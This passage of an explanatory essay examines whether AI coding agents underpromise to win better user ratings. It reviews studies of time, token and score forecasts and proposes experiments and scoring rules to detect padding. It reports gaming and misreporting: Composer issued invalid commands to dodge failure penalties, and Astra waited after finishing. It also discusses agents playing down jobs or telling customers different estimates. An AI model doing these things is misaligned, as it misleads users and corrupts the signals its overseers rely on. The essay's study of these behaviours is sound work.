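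Jackson and colleagues describe another trick that supports this explanation. Composer has to issue commands in a fixed format to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing an invalid command on tasks it was likely to fail. This protected Composer's reward just as asking a question did, although an invalid command is not a way of promising the user less. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

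The researchers don't report what users expected, or whether users were happier with edits that followed a question. Cursor could find out by showing some users a question followed by a prepared edit, and others the same edit without the question. The edit would have to be identical because a user's answer can help an agent write better code, which deserves a better response whatever the user expected.

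Jackson and colleagues argue that an agent has more trouble getting away with tricks when real users supply the reward, because people trying to get something done will object. Their objections are a reasonable defense against needless questions, which waste users' time, but a weaker one against low promises, since someone who expected little may keep a mediocre edit and never complain.

This may matter more as jobs get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours, after which the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. An agent could then play down the job in its opening message, before the user makes the judgment that sets the reward. Low promises are most likely to raise the reward when they come before that judgment.

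### Forecasts longer than the work

An agent that says a job will take an hour and finishes in twenty minutes may please its user, as padded wait estimates pleased emergency patients. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how accurately three agents forecast their completion times on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, programming, office work and automated research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in the company's Codex software, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code.

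The researchers gave each agent a task description and asked how many minutes it would need. In a separate session, the agent did the task with no time limit while a timer ran outside its working environment. The agent therefore couldn't make its forecast come true by working more slowly.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
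| Median forecast (minutes) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Median time taken (minutes) | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| Typical overestimate | About 3 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Typical error in either direction | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |

The typical overestimate is an average, so a forecast of twice the actual time and a forecast of half the actual time cancel out. The last row ignores direction, so it counts both errors as a factor of 2. Astra and Fable were often wrong by a large factor, but their overestimates only slightly outweighed their underestimates. If they were padding their forecasts, they were doing so very unevenly. Sol's tendency to overestimate was much stronger and fairly steady across short and long tasks.

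An earlier study, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), found larger overestimates on shorter jobs. Its 68 tasks, such as summarizing a text or fixing a bug, took models between 1 and 90 seconds. The study reports estimates four to seven times the real duration. The median was 6.1 times for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o.

Two small open models in the same study, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to underestimate, with median forecasts of 0.55 and 0.78 times the real duration. The comparison with the commercial models isn't entirely fair, because the researcher ran the two groups on different hardware. Garikaparthi points out that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip and 20 on a home computer, so the same forecast could be too long for one machine and too short for the other.

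The results show that agents often quote more time than they need, but neither study showed the forecasts to users, measured satisfaction, or examined how the models' training had affected their forecasts. The results therefore don't establish that long estimates lower users' expectations, or that the agents learned to give them from ratings.

The long forecasts may not count as underpromising. A model can't observe how fast its hardware produces text, so they may be honest mistakes.

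### Do agents repeat human work times?

The main rival explanation is that models learn how long work takes from text about people. A model trained on many accounts of programmers spending two days on a feature may give a human's completion time when asked for its own. Garikaparthi found something like this in the short tasks, where models predicted human-scale durations for work that took seconds.

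The simplest form of this explanation is wrong. In a preliminary study of 4,100 fresh sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast engine for running Lua programs, Fable forecast 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person.

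The agents could still be starting from the time a person would need and adjusting too little. On short tasks, neither agent claimed to be faster than a person, while on long ones they claimed to be roughly ten times faster. Adjusting too little would produce the largest overestimates on short tasks, and an earlier round of forecasts by the same two models showed this pattern. In the main study of 222 tasks, though, the overestimates depended much less on task length, so insufficient adjustment probably isn't the whole explanation.

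Another preliminary result shows how an agent can appear to pad its forecasts just because it works quickly. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild programs from compiled versions and documentation. Both agents forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts look accurate, but GPT-5.5 stopped after an average of 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were about four times too long. The same thing seems to have happened in the main study, where all three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes and Sol, the fastest, appeared to pad the most.

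Fable and Sol also both forecast that they would finish slightly sooner than "a frontier AI agent". If training on ratings had taught them to understate their own speed in particular, they should have forecast that they would finish later.

### Agents underestimate other costs

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) asked eight coding models to predict their own token use on 500 software tasks, and every model tended to predict too little. If ratings had taught agents to be cautious in general, these forecasts should have been too high, like the completion times agents quote, because users pay for tokens and dislike unexpectedly large bills.

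In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same bias with a different method. They recorded agents doing puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management, then replayed each recording up to various points and asked the agent what it would still need in order to finish. In all 20 combinations of five models and four settings, the agents underestimated more often than they overestimated. On runs that eventually failed, the agents still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

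This is overpromising, and it fits the idea that long time forecasts come from human writing. People often write about how many hours a job took, but until recently had no reason to write about how many tokens it used. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both studies used older models than AgentTime did. Users also probably discuss time with an assistant more often than tokens, so ratings could have affected only the time forecasts.

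In the program-rebuilding tasks, Sol usually overestimated the score of its finished work, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, often by more than 10 percentage points. Opus 5 estimated 86% on two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. This looks more like underpromising than anything in the token studies, although Opus 5 couldn't see the tests that determined the score and may have lowered its estimates to allow for undetected mistakes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko didn't test whether training on ratings caused these low estimates.

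### How to test for padding

An experiment could test whether models forecast long completion times because they repeat human work times or because users' ratings reward long forecasts. It would mainly compare copies of the same model before and after training. One copy would train on users' ratings of whole jobs, each of which began with a time forecast. Another would train on the same jobs, scored by automated checks that ignore the forecast. If models merely repeat human times, the forecasts should be too long before this training starts and change by similar amounts in both copies. If ratings reward long forecasts, the forecasts should lengthen more in the copy trained on ratings.

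The experimenters should compare the forecasts in minutes as well as in multiples of the time taken. Training may make an agent faster, and an unchanged forecast of 15 minutes would then look more padded.

They should also collect private and user-facing estimates, for example by having the agent give one estimate to a scheduling program that needs an accurate number and another to a customer. Both requests should ask for the agent's median completion time, because a customer might otherwise reasonably get a more cautious figure than the program. If the agent tells the program 6 minutes and the customer 15, it has a shorter forecast that it isn't giving the customer.

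Finally, the experimenters could tell the agent, at random, either that the customer will rate the job or that nobody will. Longer time estimates when the agent expects a rating would suggest that it adjusts them because of the rating. Even if the estimates didn't differ, ratings could still be the cause of long estimates, because an agent that learned to quote long times in training may do so whether or not it expects a rating.

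The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Effect of training on ratings | Private and user-facing estimates | Effect of announcing a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats human work times | Little, since forecasts are already long | About the same | None |
| Ratings reinforced a general habit of quoting long times | Forecasts lengthen | About the same | None |
| The agent pads forecasts to get better ratings | Forecasts lengthen | User-facing estimates are longer | Forecasts lengthen |

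More than one explanation could be true. The forecasts might start out too long because they are based on human work times, and user ratings might then keep them too long because users like early finishes.

Small differences between estimates could come from wording alone. In AgentTime's preliminary study, changing "complete" to "finish" in the question shifted Fable's forecasts by about 11% and Sol's by 7%. The experimenters would therefore need to test several wordings of each request and find a gap well above 10% before concluding that an agent was telling the customer something different.

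They would also have to keep the agent's standing instructions the same. A December 2025 copy of the *Claude Code System Prompt* tells the agent to plan "without time estimates" and never to suggest that something will take two to three weeks. An agent with this instruction may give few forecasts regardless of how its model was trained. The instruction may no longer apply to newer models, as Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of the prompt for Opus 5 and Fable 5. Comparing an old agent with a new one could therefore confuse a change in training with a change in instructions.

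### Scoring promises against results

A developer who can't run the full experiment can still record what an agent promised and what happened. If the agent forecasts its median completion time, about half of its forecasts should be too high. If 83% are, as with Sol, the forecasts are too long, whatever the reason.

Ranges are more informative than single numbers, but an agent could make them safe by making them very wide. Lin and colleagues use a score that prevents this. If the actual figure falls outside the range, the score is 0. If it falls inside, the score is

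1 − (top of range − bottom of range) / actual figure

with a minimum of 0. For a job that takes 10 minutes, the scores would be as follows.

| Forecast (minutes) | Contains the actual time? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | Yes | 0.7 |
| 5 to 14 | Yes | 0.1 |
| 8 to 30 | Yes | 0 |
| 20 to 25 | No | 0 |

An agent that quotes 20 to 25 minutes and finishes early scores 0, even if the user is delighted. A forecast that is too low, such as 3 to 5 minutes, would also score 0, so the developer should separately record whether each missed forecast was too high or too low. If an agent were padding its forecasts, most of its misses would be too high.

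The score also penalizes agents that turn down work they could do. Answering that a job is impossible within the budget earns 0 if the recorded run went on to succeed. The five models made this mistake at 2.2% to 6.6% of the points tested on successful runs, so they were rarely too pessimistic about whether they could finish.

Lin and colleagues trained a small model to predict how many tokens it would need for a puzzle game, but its predicted ranges contained the true number only 47% of the time. Since forecasting is hard even for a model trained to do it, a developer needs many results before calling an agent too pessimistic, just as with surgeons' forecasts.

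A developer who rewards accurate forecasts also has to stop the agent from making a padded forecast come true by waiting. In another part of AgentTime, agents had to work for a set time, and Astra finished within 5% of that time on 63% of its runs. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers classified from transcripts, Astra appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to wait. Astra was following an instruction about time, but an agent that can do this could also quote an hour, finish in twenty minutes and wait for the other forty. Measuring the time in a separate session, as AgentTime did for its forecasts, prevents this.

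The same approach works for promises about scope. If an agent keeps offering to fix one function and then repairs the whole file, the record will show that it delivers more than it promises. To check whether Composer asks unnecessary questions, a developer could take the requests on which it asked for clarification and have another copy attempt the edits without asking. Many of the questions were unnecessary if users would have kept most of those edits, but Composer was right to ask if the copy mostly misunderstood what users wanted.
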